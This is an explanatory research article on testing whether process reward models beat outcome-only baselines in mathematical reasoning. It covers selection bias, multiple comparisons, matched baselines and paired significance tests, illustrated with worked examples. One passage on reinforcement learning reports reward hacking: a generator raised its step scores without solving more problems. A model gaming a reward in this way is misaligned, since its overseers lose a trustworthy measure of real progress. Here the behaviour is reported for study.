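# Testing whether process reward models beat outcome-only baselines: selection effects, multiple comparisons and benchmark reuse

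## What is being compared, and where selection enters

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a worked solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score and is trained only on whether each example's final answer was right. Developers use both to tell good solutions from bad ones when no answer key is available.

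Step labels are expensive. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained the process reward model in *Let's Verify Step by Step* on about 800,000 step labels from human labelers, whereas a short program can check a final answer. A process reward model therefore has to beat the cheaper outcome-only baseline to be worth building. Papers often report that it does. However, researchers also tend to try many versions on the same few collections of problems, known as benchmarks, and the version that scores highest may owe part of its lead to luck.

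### Two kinds of reward model

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, described the method that later outcome reward models followed. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator, the language model that writes candidate solutions. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, then trained a second model to predict the mark.

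A process reward model needs a label for every step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. A language model continues the solution from a given step eight times, and the step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. These labels derive from final answers, but the reward model still learns from step labels and scores steps.

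A problem from Cobbe and colleagues shows the difference between process and outcome reward models. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? The correct solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6 each. Suppose a generator uses 10 for a dozen and writes 8 dozen, 80 cookies, 5 each. A process reward model might score the three steps 0.98, 0.10 and 0.50 (the scores are invented for illustration). An outcome reward model would return one score for the whole solution, say 0.30. Both models rate the solution poorly, but only the step scores show where the mistake is.

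To rank this solution against others, the researcher has to combine its step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct, which here gives 0.049. Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest score, 0.10. The choice affects rankings because the product penalises long solutions. Ten steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.60 and three such steps have a product of 0.86, while the minimum is 0.95 in both cases.

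The argument for step labels is that they give information about the reasoning that final answers don't. A solution to the cookie problem that adds 4 and 2 to get 6 has the right answer but no valid reasoning. It enters an outcome reward model's training data as a correct example, whereas a human labeler would mark its first step wrong. When the final answer is wrong, the outcome label shows that a long derivation contains an error but not where it is. Lightman and colleagues think this difficulty in locating errors explains most of the advantage they found for step labels.

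However, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that their outcome reward models' predictions agreed more closely with labels of step correctness than with the outcome labels used in training. They warned that this might be specific to GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems they used. Where it does hold, an outcome reward model already provides much of the information that step labels would add.

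### Choosing solutions and supplying rewards

In the simpler of the two uses, called best-of-N, the researcher samples N solutions to a problem from an unchanged generator and submits the one the reward model scores highest. Published values of N range from 8 to well over a thousand.

The usual baseline is majority voting, which submits the most frequent final answer among the N samples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as "self-consistency" in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It needs no reward model, labels or further training, and it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. A reward model that cannot beat majority voting adds training and computation without improving accuracy. Majority voting requires answers that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't work for proofs or essays.

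Majority voting and best-of-N can pick different answers. Suppose five solutions to the cookie problem end in 6, 5, 6, 5 and 5, with reward-model scores of 0.90, 0.05, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05. Majority voting submits 5 because it is the most common answer, while best-of-5 submits 6 because the top-scoring solution ends in 6. Weighted voting, a hybrid of the two, adds up the scores for each answer and also submits 6, by 1.60 to 0.20. Uesato and colleagues used weighted voting for their main results because it did slightly better than taking the top-scoring solution.

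The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself. The generator writes solutions, each solution receives a reward, and training makes solutions like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The researcher then tests the generator, often on a single solution per problem. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, the outcome reward model gave one reward at the end of each solution, while the process reward model gave a reward after every step.

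Many current training runs have no outcome reward model, because a program checks the final answer directly. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes a weakness of this arrangement under a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of solutions to one problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, the generator learns nothing from them. With a chance p of solving the problem and G solutions in the group, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the generator solves 5% of the time and a group of eight, that is 66%. Step scores could help in these cases, since two wrong solutions can differ in how much of their reasoning is sound. But the generator may learn to raise the score without solving more problems, which is called reward hacking. Agrawal and colleagues observed this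 when they trained directly on combined step scores. The scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat.

Step rewards can come from sources other than a process reward model, and results obtained that way do not test whether process reward models beat outcome-only baselines. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a small model on GSM8K and reported 63.73% accuracy with step rewards and 53.75% with final-answer rewards. Their step rewards came from a rule that matched each calculation to the benchmark's reference solution. The ten-point gap is evidence about detailed feedback from a known solution, but it provides little evidence about a learned scorer that must judge steps without one.

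Success in selecting solutions does not necessarily carry over to reinforcement learning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that process reward models are often the better choice for selection but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

### Selecting a solution and selecting a variant

Best-of-N is itself a form of selection, but its measured accuracy is a fair estimate of what the whole system achieves. The reward model chooses a solution without access to the answer key, and the researcher then grades that solution against the key, so poor choices lower the measured accuracy. Selection does inflate the reward model's own scores, because the highest of 100 scores will tend to overstate the quality of its solution, but nobody reports that score as the result. Cobbe and colleagues found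 that accuracy rose as they gave their verifier more solutions to choose from, up to about 400, and then began to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight samples is right. A selector would reach this score if it used the answer key to choose among the samples. Real selectors don't have the key, so pass@8 serves there as an upper bound.

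Researchers have the benchmark's answer key when they choose among variants. A variant is a complete configuration that could have gone into the paper, consisting of a model, a saved stage of its training (a checkpoint), a random seed, a rule for combining step scores, and the other settings. Each variant's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus some luck in which problems the benchmark contains. Five variants with the same true accuracy would still get different results, and the best result would on average be higher than that true accuracy. Choosing by measured accuracy therefore favours lucky variants as well as good ones, and the luck will not carry over to new problems.

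Uesato and colleagues report running reinforcement learning for five rounds and keeping whichever of the five models had the lowest error on the test problems, which biases the reported error downward. For their reward models, they chose the checkpoint that did best on 256 problems set aside from the training data, so that choice did not bias the test results. They used the test-set rule for all their reinforcement-learning runs, both process-based and outcome-based, so some of the bias should cancel when the two are compared, but it would not cancel if one side had been given more tries.

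Lightman and colleagues tried four ways of turning step scores into a solution score. Accuracy on their 500 test problems ranged from 77.4% to 78.2%, and the headline figure is 78.2%. That range is a difference of four problems, so the choice made little difference here. Selection can also favour competing models. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) evaluates several process reward models on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution. For three of the competing models, it sets the cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect" at the value that scores highest on the benchmark's own MATH problems.

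### Luck, and how it adds up

A benchmark is a sample of problems, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different accuracy. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy p on n independent problems, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.9 percentage points for 78% accuracy on 500 problems. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. It extends roughly two standard errors either side of the measured accuracy, here from about 74% to 82%.

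The null hypothesis in these comparisons is that the two systems have the same true accuracy. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers declare a difference real when the p-value falls below 0.05. When there is no real difference, 5% of tests will still declare one, which is called a false positive.

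A 5% risk of a false positive is tolerable for one test. Suppose a researcher compares 20 variants of a process reward model with an outcome-only baseline, such as an outcome reward model or majority voting. If no variant is truly better or worse than the baseline and the tests are independent, the probability that all 20 tests avoid a false positive is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore about 64%. With five tests, it is about 23%.

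The 64% includes false positives in which the process reward model appears to lose. If errors in the two directions are equally likely, about 40% of such searches would produce at least one false win. The 64% also assumes that the tests are independent, which real tests rarely are. Variants that share a baseline and a set of problems have correlated results, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If all 20 variants gave identical answers, that chance would be 5%.

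Twenty results is a realistic number to choose from. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests each reward model with six generators and five values of N, which gives 30 accuracies per model. Varying the seed or scoring rule would add more. The paper averages over the values of N, which is safer than picking the one with the most favorable result.

### Three problems that need different remedies

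Sometimes there are many comparisons, but all of them are known. *Math-Shepherd*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, compares its process reward model with an outcome reward model using three generators on two benchmarks, which gives six comparisons. A researcher can write down a grid like that before the first run and report every cell. One cell may still look like a success by chance, but a stricter standard for each test can limit that risk to a chosen level.

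Reporting only the best of several variants distorts the estimated size of the gain as well as the conclusion about whether there is one. The best variant's score tends to be biased upward, which statisticians call the winner's curse. A process reward model may be better than its baseline, but by less than the published lead. If the paper leaves out the losing variants, readers cannot tell how many there were.

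Adaptive reuse is harder to deal with. It occurs when researchers look at results on a set of problems, decide what to try next, and test the new idea on the same problems. The 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues drew at random from the test portion of MATH, a benchmark harder than GSM8K, have been exposed to this kind of reuse. Wang, Li and colleagues used them within the year, under the name MATH500. Agrawal and colleagues and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* used them in 2026, and all the best-of-N results in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, come from them. A team that adopts a scoring rule because it did well on those problems has drawn on their answers, even if it never trained on them. No one can list the comparisons in advance, because each depends on earlier results, many of them from other laboratories.

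## Setting up a fair comparison before any test is run

A research group can write down its own choices before it has any results to choose between, even though it cannot control how often other laboratories have used a benchmark. The best place to start is the claim, because it determines which baseline is fair.

### Stating the claim

The claim "process reward models beat outcome reward models" is too vague to test, because the answer can change with the generator, the problems and the number of solutions sampled per problem. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares a process reward model and an outcome reward model, each with 72 billion parameters. When they choose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter generator, the process reward model averages 69.3% over seven benchmarks and the outcome reward model 68.9%. With a 72-billion-parameter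 generator, the outcome reward model leads by 70.8% to 70.7%. The outcome reward model also leads, by 60.5% to 59.2%, on six benchmarks with the smaller generator and 64 solutions per problem.

The averages also depend on which benchmarks are included. One of those six is AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, which gets as much weight as the 500 problems of MATH500. The outcome reward model solves 11 of the 30 and the process reward model solves 7. On the other five benchmarks, the process reward model averages 66.3% and the outcome reward model 65.3%, so the four-problem difference on AIME24 decides which model has the higher six-benchmark average.

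The claim should also specify whether it concerns one trained model or a training method. Anyone can download and score a trained model, but a training method has to work again when someone else applies it to other data or another backbone (the pretrained language model from which a reward model starts). *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called ImplicitPRM. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* retrained one version of it with a different backbone and different data, then tested it on some of the same candidate solutions. The result from one training run would have been a poor guide to the other. Best-of-64 accuracy fell from 28.0% to 17.6% on solutions by Mistral-7B and rose from 53.0% to 62.8% on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B.

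ImplicitPRM scores individual steps but needs only final-answer labels for training, so "process" in the claim could mean either step scores or step labels. It scores a whole solution y as β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_θ(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability from a reference copy without that training, and β is a constant. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so the same formula also scores each step. If ImplicitPRM beats an ordinary outcome reward model, that is evidence that step scores help, but not that step labels are worth buying. To justify the cost of step labels, a researcher has to compare models trained with and without them.

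### Matching the baseline

A comparison of methods should hold everything else equal, starting with the backbone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* used the Math-Shepherd data to train reward models from two backbones and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step. The average score was 27.8 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 21.8 with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. That six-point gap is almost three times the gap between the two best methods on the larger backbone.

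Training problems and solutions matter even more in some cases. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, described a way to clean up noisy automatic step labels and reported a ProcessBench score of 59.1. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* applied the cleaning procedure to the older Math-Shepherd data, with the same backbone, and got 29.1. Its own method, LCA, scored 40.2, above the retrained SCAN model but well below the published one. The retrained score is the relevant one for comparing methods on fixed data, while the published score is more useful to someone choosing a model to use.

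Two methods trained on the same number of solutions can use very different amounts of computation. Automatically labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations. Yuan and colleagues estimated that their version of Math-Shepherd used 38.8 times as much computation, for data collection and training together, as one version of ImplicitPRM. A researcher can fairly compare step labels with outcome labels in two ways, which may produce different winners. Training both sides on the same solutions tests whether step labels carry useful information. The researcher can also give both sides the same computing budget, so that the outcome side trains on many more solutions, to test whether step labels are the better use of that budget.

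The baseline should also score the same candidate solutions, using the same code, as the model it is compared with. Copying its accuracy from another paper is risky. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* and Ding and colleagues both tested the public model RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B on the MATH benchmark, using it to choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and ranking each solution by its lowest step score. They reported accuracies of 84.3% and 87.3%, respectively. Majority voting scored 87.1% and 87.3%, so the sampled solutions were probably of similar quality, and the difference more likely comes from how each group ran the reward model. That three-point difference is larger than many of the gains reported in this field. Ding and colleagues avoided the problem in their own best-of-8 comparison by rescoring every model on one set of solutions.

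Inference compute, the computation used to answer problems, matters most when the baseline is majority voting, because the time a reward model takes to score every candidate could instead go to generating more samples for the vote. Yuan and colleagues found that adding an ordinary reward model to a 7-billion-parameter generator doubled the total processor time, so a fair comparison for best-of-64 would be majority voting over about 128 samples. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, the reward model added only 11%, equivalent to about seven more samples. ImplicitPRM, which runs two models to score each solution, tripled the total with the small generator. These ratios depend on the software, and Yuan and colleagues used different programs for generating and scoring, so each group should measure its own.

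### Giving both sides the same number of attempts

Suppose a researcher trains 50 variants of a process reward model, keeps the best, and compares it with one outcome reward model trained with default settings. If all 51 models are equally accurate and equally likely to benefit from luck, each has the same chance of getting the top score, so a process reward model will come first about 98% of the time. If the luck specific to each variant is independent and typically amounts to one percentage point, the best of the 50 will score about 2.2 points above their average.

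Luck is only part of the advantage, because training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each update, also affect accuracy. If the default learning rate lowers both methods' accuracy by three points, a researcher who makes 50 attempts with one method and a single attempt with the other will probably find a better rate only for the first. This gain is real, so it will persist on new problems. A holdout, a set of problems that the researcher keeps out of training and selection, removes the bias from luck but cannot correct for unequal tuning.

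In a fair comparison, both sides get the same number of attempts, and every attempt is judged on the same development problems, which are set aside for making choices. Process reward models require an extra choice, which is how to combine the step scores, and each rule tried counts as an attempt. Testing four scoring rules on each of five trained models uses 20 attempts but only five training runs, while the outcome-only baseline may need 20 training runs for its 20 attempts. A researcher who can't do that many runs can fix the scoring rule in advance and tune only the settings that both sides share.

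Using identical settings is an easier but weaker alternative. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains all the methods on a given backbone with the same learning rate and for one pass through the data. This prevents anyone from tuning the learning rate for a preferred method, but the shared value may still suit one method better than another.

The same paper shows that tuning can be uneven across methods even when researchers disclose it. Three competing methods, OmegaPRM, ImplicitPRM and PQM, produce step scores with no natural cut-off, so the researchers tuned one for each method on each backbone, using ProcessBench's MATH subset. PQM's cut-off is 0.2 on both backbones, while OmegaPRM's is 0.4 on one and 0.2 on the other. This tuning helps the three methods on the MATH subset and in any average that includes it. LCA also benefits from tuning on this subset, because the researchers chose its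 temperature from 20 candidates by their scores on the same problems. The temperature controls how strongly training concentrates on the step that looks most likely to be wrong. The retrained Math-Shepherd and SCAN models received neither kind of tuning.

Leaving out the MATH subset removes the problems used to make these choices. On the larger backbone, LCA leads the runner-up, PQM, by 40.2 to 38.1 over all four ProcessBench subsets. Over the remaining three, the lead is 37.3 to 36.2, about half as large. In another experiment with questions from many subjects, the paper chose the temperature on 8,401 development examples and measured the result on 8,360 others. This procedure is better when there is enough labeled data.

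Publishing every attempt also helps. Yuan and colleagues trained six versions of ImplicitPRM and one version of Math-Shepherd on the same data. The six versions averaged between 45.7% and 50.4% in best-of-N, and Math-Shepherd averaged 47.8%. Four versions beat Math-Shepherd, one tied and one scored lower. Because the paper reports all six, readers can see that the advantage depends on the version. If it had reported only the best one, ImplicitPRM would have seemed to have a reliable 2.6-point advantage.

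### Choices that create hidden variants

Many variants need no further training. The researcher changes how they use or test an existing model, which may take minutes and often goes unreported in the published paper.

The rule for combining step scores is the clearest example. The flawed cookie solution scored 0.049 by the product of its step scores, 0.10 by the minimum, 0.50 by the last step and 0.53 by the mean. Which rule is sensible depends on what the scores mean. The product suits a model that scores each step by the probability that it is correct, given that the earlier steps are. A model trained on automatic labels like Math-Shepherd's instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Its scores for a sound solution to a hard problem might rise from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.9 as the difficult parts get done. The product of those scores is 0.27, but the estimated chance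 of success is 0.9, because the last score already takes the earlier steps into account.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* trained one process reward model on the Math-Shepherd labels and another on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. With last-step scoring, the Math-Shepherd model averages 65.4% in best-of-8 and the human-label model 64.7%. With minimum scoring, the human-label model leads by 65.6% to 64.9%. There is a good argument for giving each model the rule that suits its labels, provided the researcher chooses the rules before seeing the test results. Otherwise, a researcher who wanted either model to win could pick the rule that favors it.

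*The Weakest Link Tells It All* combines step scores in two different ways within one best-of-N comparison. It multiplies them for LCA, Math-Shepherd and SCAN, whose scores are probabilities, and takes the minimum for OmegaPRM, ImplicitPRM and PQM, following their original papers. However, Ding and colleagues took the minimum for SCAN. For the model that the Qwen team trained on Math-Shepherd labels, multiplying the step scores did 1.1 points worse than using the last step's score. LCA's average lead over SCAN is 1.0 point, so multiplying may have lowered the results for SCAN and Math-Shepherd by about as much as that lead. Only rescoring the same solutions under each rule could show whether it did.

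In the same comparison, whether LCA comes first depends on N, the number of solutions per problem. It comes first with all three generators when N is 32 or 64, but with none of them when N is 8. Its narrowest win, 31.2% to 31.0%, is a difference of one problem in 500.

The best model can also differ between plain best-of-N and weighted voting. Yuan and colleagues found that the version of ImplicitPRM trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions was best at picking a single solution, but a version trained on individual solutions came first when they added up scores by final answer. That second version beat majority voting only when combined with it.

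Checkpoints and seeds add more variants. In an early experiment for *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a reward model's ProcessBench score rose and then collapsed during a single training run, so the score depended heavily on when training stopped. A new random seed also produces a different model from the same recipe, so choosing the best of five seeds counts as five attempts.

The table shows how much the published setups for best-of-N differ.

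| Source | Scoring rule | N | Generators | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Minimum | 4, 16, 64 | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B | MATH500 |
| *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* | Product; last step and minimum in an appendix | 8; 64 in an appendix | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Seven at N = 8, six at N = 64 |
| Ding and colleagues | Minimum | 8 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Four |
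| *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | Product for three methods, minimum for three | 8, 32, 64 | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 |

All of these setups are defensible, so it is hard to challenge the choice among them afterwards. Four scoring rules, five values of N, three generators and seven benchmarks give 4 × 5 × 3 × 7 = 420 possible comparisons between one trained process reward model and one baseline. Two ways of voting and three seeds raise the number to 2,520. If the two models were equally good in all 420 comparisons and each test had a 5% false positive rate, an average of 21 would show a significant difference, about half of them favouring the process reward model. Many of the comparisons are correlated, so the false positives would tend to cluster, but the average would still be 21.

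The 420 possible comparisons matter even if a researcher runs only some of them. A researcher who sees no gain at N = 8, then tries N = 64 and finds one, has chosen a comparison after seeing some of the results. Fixing choices in advance reduces the number of possible comparisons. Averaging over the seven benchmarks leaves 60, naming one generator and one N then leaves four, and choosing the scoring rule on development problems leaves one.

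### Choosing what to measure

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, which is a different ability from picking a solution with the right answer. Some of its solutions are correct, and for these the model must report no error. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that approves nearly everything scores badly. On the olympiad-level problems in the Omni-MATH subset, one model trained on Math-Shepherd labels recognised 95.0% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) also tests step judgments, but it separates kinds of error, including redundant steps and missing conditions, so it can show which kinds a model misses.

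A model that leads on one measure may tie or trail on the other. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares step labels from automatic continuations, another language model's judgments, and people. Models trained on these labels average 65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9%, respectively, in best-of-8. On ProcessBench their order is reversed, with scores of 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5. The 72-billion-parameter process and outcome reward models differ by only 0.4 points in best-of-8 with the smaller generator, but on ProcessBench the process reward model scores 78.3 and the outcome reward model, applied to one partial solution at a time, scores 38.9.

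Part of the disagreement comes from solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Best-of-N evaluation counts them as successes. A process reward model that detects the fault gives such a solution a low score, and may lose a point if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer. The Qwen team checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found that these faults became more common as problems got harder.

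A best-of-N win also may not always come from judging the process. For four public process reward models, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score has a large influence whether step scores are combined by product or by minimum, so these models may act partly as outcome reward models. Claims about detecting errors therefore need a test of error detection rather than best-of-N, which is the test for claims about accuracy.

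A claim about reinforcement learning must be tested with a training run. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests general-purpose reward models, mostly by asking them to pick the one good response out of four. The scores correlated strongly with best-of-N accuracy but were a less reliable guide to reinforcement learning, where the result also depended on how well the reward model matched the generator being trained, for example whether both came from the same base model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues advise against choosing a reward model for training by rank alone. Their benchmark scores whole responses, so its correlations may not carry over to step scores.

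### A plan for one primary comparison

A plan is useful only if it rules out most of the possible comparisons. It should name one primary comparison, which decides whether the claim succeeds, and list everything else as secondary. The following plan, with illustrative numbers, would be enough for a claim that step labels improve the selection of solutions.

- The claim is that training on step labels gives higher best-of-64 accuracy than training on final-answer labels alone, for competition mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator.
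- Both reward models start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and train on the same solutions to the same problems. We will report the extra computation that the step labels required.
- Each side gets 20 attempts, drawn at random from ranges written down here. We will compare them on 1,000 development problems. The scoring rule is part of each process attempt, and the options are product, minimum, last step and mean.
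- We will retrain the best configuration from each side with five new seeds and keep the final checkpoint of every run.
- The test set is 1,000 problems that neither side has used for training or tuning. We will sample 64 solutions to each problem once, and every model will score those same solutions.
- The primary result is the difference in accuracy, averaged over the five seeds, with a 95% confidence interval and one two-sided test at the 5% level that pairs the results problem by problem.
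- Secondary results are best-of-8, weighted voting, majority voting with equal processor time, and ProcessBench. We will report all of them, whatever they show, and none can replace the primary result.
- We will date and explain any change to this plan, and state whether we had seen test results when we made it.

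## Testing a single difference on one benchmark

The primary result of such a plan is the difference between two systems' accuracies on the same problems. To judge whether luck could explain that difference, a researcher needs to know how accurate each system is and how often both fail on the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) draws on experiment design in other sciences to set out methods for doing this with language-model benchmarks. For comparing two models, he mainly recommends analyzing the difference on each problem instead of comparing overall scores.

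### The paired standard error

Each problem gets a score of +1 if only the process reward model gets it right, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. If b of the n problems score +1 and c score −1, the accuracy difference, D, is the average score, (b − c)/n. The share of discordant items, meaning problems that exactly one system gets right, is d = (b + c)/n.

The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every discordant item has a squared score of 1 and every other problem has a squared score of 0, so the average of the squares is d and the variance is d − D². The standard error of an average over n independent problems is the square root of the variance divided by n:

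SE = √((d − D²)/n)

Dividing D by the standard error gives z, the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero. When z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the two-sided p-value is below 0.05.

Suppose a process reward model solves six more problems than its baseline on a 100-problem benchmark. If the process reward model alone solves 12 problems and the baseline alone solves 6, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 percentage points and z is 1.4. If the counts are 6 and 0, the standard error is 2.4 points and z is 2.5. Each model's accuracy could be the same in both cases, but the difference is significant only with the 6–0 split.

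Researchers who have only the two accuracies often combine their separate standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). This formula assumes that the two systems' errors are unrelated. It usually overstates the standard error of the difference, because problems that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

### A gap of 29 problems

In the best-known comparison of process and outcome reward models, Lightman and colleagues had each model choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 391 problems (78.2%) and the outcome reward model for 362 (72.4%), a gap of 29 problems.

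If the two models' errors were independent, the expected share of discordant problems would be 0.782 × 0.276 + 0.218 × 0.724, or about 37%, which would give a standard error of 2.7 points and a z of 2.1. If only 15% of the problems were discordant, the standard error would be 1.7 points and z would be 3.4. The table also includes the lowest and highest shares possible with these accuracies. Its last column comes from an exact test explained below.

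| Discordant share | Solved only by process model / only by outcome model | Standard error | z | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 29 / 0 | 1.0 points | 5.5 | below 0.000001 |
| 15.0% | 52 / 23 | 1.7 points | 3.4 | 0.001 |
| 37.4% | 108 / 79 | 2.7 points | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| 49.4% | 138 / 109 | 3.1 points | 1.9 | 0.07 |

In a single test, the difference is significant at the 5% level unless the two models' errors overlap less than they would by chance. That is unlikely because both models chose from the same solutions, so they could disagree only on problems where those solutions included both right and wrong answers. However, a p-value of 0.04 is much weaker evidence than 0.001, and the gap can determine whether the result is significant once a researcher sets a stricter threshold to allow for several comparisons. The size of the gain is also less certain when the models share fewer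 errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 9.2 points with 15% discordant items, and from 0.5 to 11.1 points with independent errors.

Checking whether the two models' confidence intervals overlap cannot replace this test. The process reward model's interval is 74.6% to 81.8%, and the outcome reward model's is 68.5% to 76.3%. These intervals overlap, but the difference between the models is significant even if their errors are independent.

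Readers can't easily guess the overlap, because it varies widely between benchmarks. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, compared fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model. The correlation between two versions' right and wrong answers was 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. For two systems with the same accuracy p and a correlation r between their results, the discordant share is 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). At 75% accuracy, correlations of 0.40 and 0.94 give discordant shares of 22.5% and 2.3%. With the same number of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about three times as large at the GSM8K correlation.

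Papers should therefore publish b and c alongside the two accuracies. A file recording whether each system solved each problem is even better, because later researchers can use it to run a paired comparison with a new model.

### An exact test for small counts

The calculation of z relies on a normal approximation, which needs a reasonable number of discordant items. McNemar's exact test, a version of a method named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, works with any number. It ignores the problems on which both systems succeed or both fail, since these don't favor either one. If the two systems are equally accurate, each discordant item is as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. With m = b + c discordant items, the two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting at least max(b, c) heads in m tosses, up to a maximum of 1:

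p = 2 × Σ C(m, k)/2^m, summed from k = max(b, c) to m

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m.

Lightman and colleagues also used a set of 45 AP Calculus questions, of which the process reward model solved 39 and the outcome reward model solved 31. If the process reward model solved every question that the outcome reward model did, plus eight more, the p-value is 0.008. If the outcome reward model alone solved two questions and the process reward model alone solved ten, the p-value is 0.039. If those counts were three and eleven, the p-value is 0.057, and the difference is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

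Readers can also use the exact test when a paper reports only accuracies. The p-value is 0.063 for a split of 5 to 0 and 0.031 for a split of 6 to 0. A lead of fewer than six problems therefore can't be significant at the 5% level, however much the errors overlap. Six problems are 20 points on a benchmark of 30 problems, 1.2 points on one of 500, and about half a point on GSM8K's 1,319. The one-problem lead for LCA in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* has a p-value of 1 whatever the overlap.

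For two systems near 75% accuracy on 500 problems, a lead of more than about 5.5 points is significant even if their errors are independent. Many published gains on MATH500 lie between 1.2 and 5.5 points, where readers need to know the number of discordant items to judge significance.

### Four sources of variation

The paired standard error estimates how much the difference would vary with a new set of problems. A researcher who repeated the whole study would also sample new solutions, retrain the reward models with new random seeds, and perhaps use another generator.

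#### Problems and sampled solutions

Miller splits the score on each problem into the system's average score on that problem and chance variation in a particular attempt. The variance of a benchmark score over n problems is then (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, where Var(x) measures how much average scores differ between problems, and E[σ²] is the average variance between repeated attempts at the same problem. The paired standard error from a single run includes both sources of variance.

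Repeating the run reduces only the variance that comes from luck in individual attempts. If the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that luck accounts for two-thirds of the total variance. Two attempts per problem then reduce the total by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can remove the third that isn't due to luck in the attempts. In best-of-64, each attempt requires a fresh set of 64 solutions, so repetition takes a lot of compute.

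In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of sampling by running each of nine trained models 20 times with different seeds. The models answered directly, without a reward model to choose among solutions. Accuracy varied by up to 15 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24 and by up to 13 points on the 40 problems of AMC'23. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

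Their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, show that repeating runs removes only part of the error. Over ten runs on AIME'24, the model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Averaging the ten runs reduces the error from this variation to 1.5 points. But a single-run score near 29% on 30 problems has a total standard error of about 8.3 points, and about 6.7 points would remain from the choice of problems even with no variation between runs. On MATH500, the model averaged 84.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the standard error from the choice of problems is about 1.6 points. An error bar based only on variation between runs would make the MATH500 score look about five times as precise as it is.

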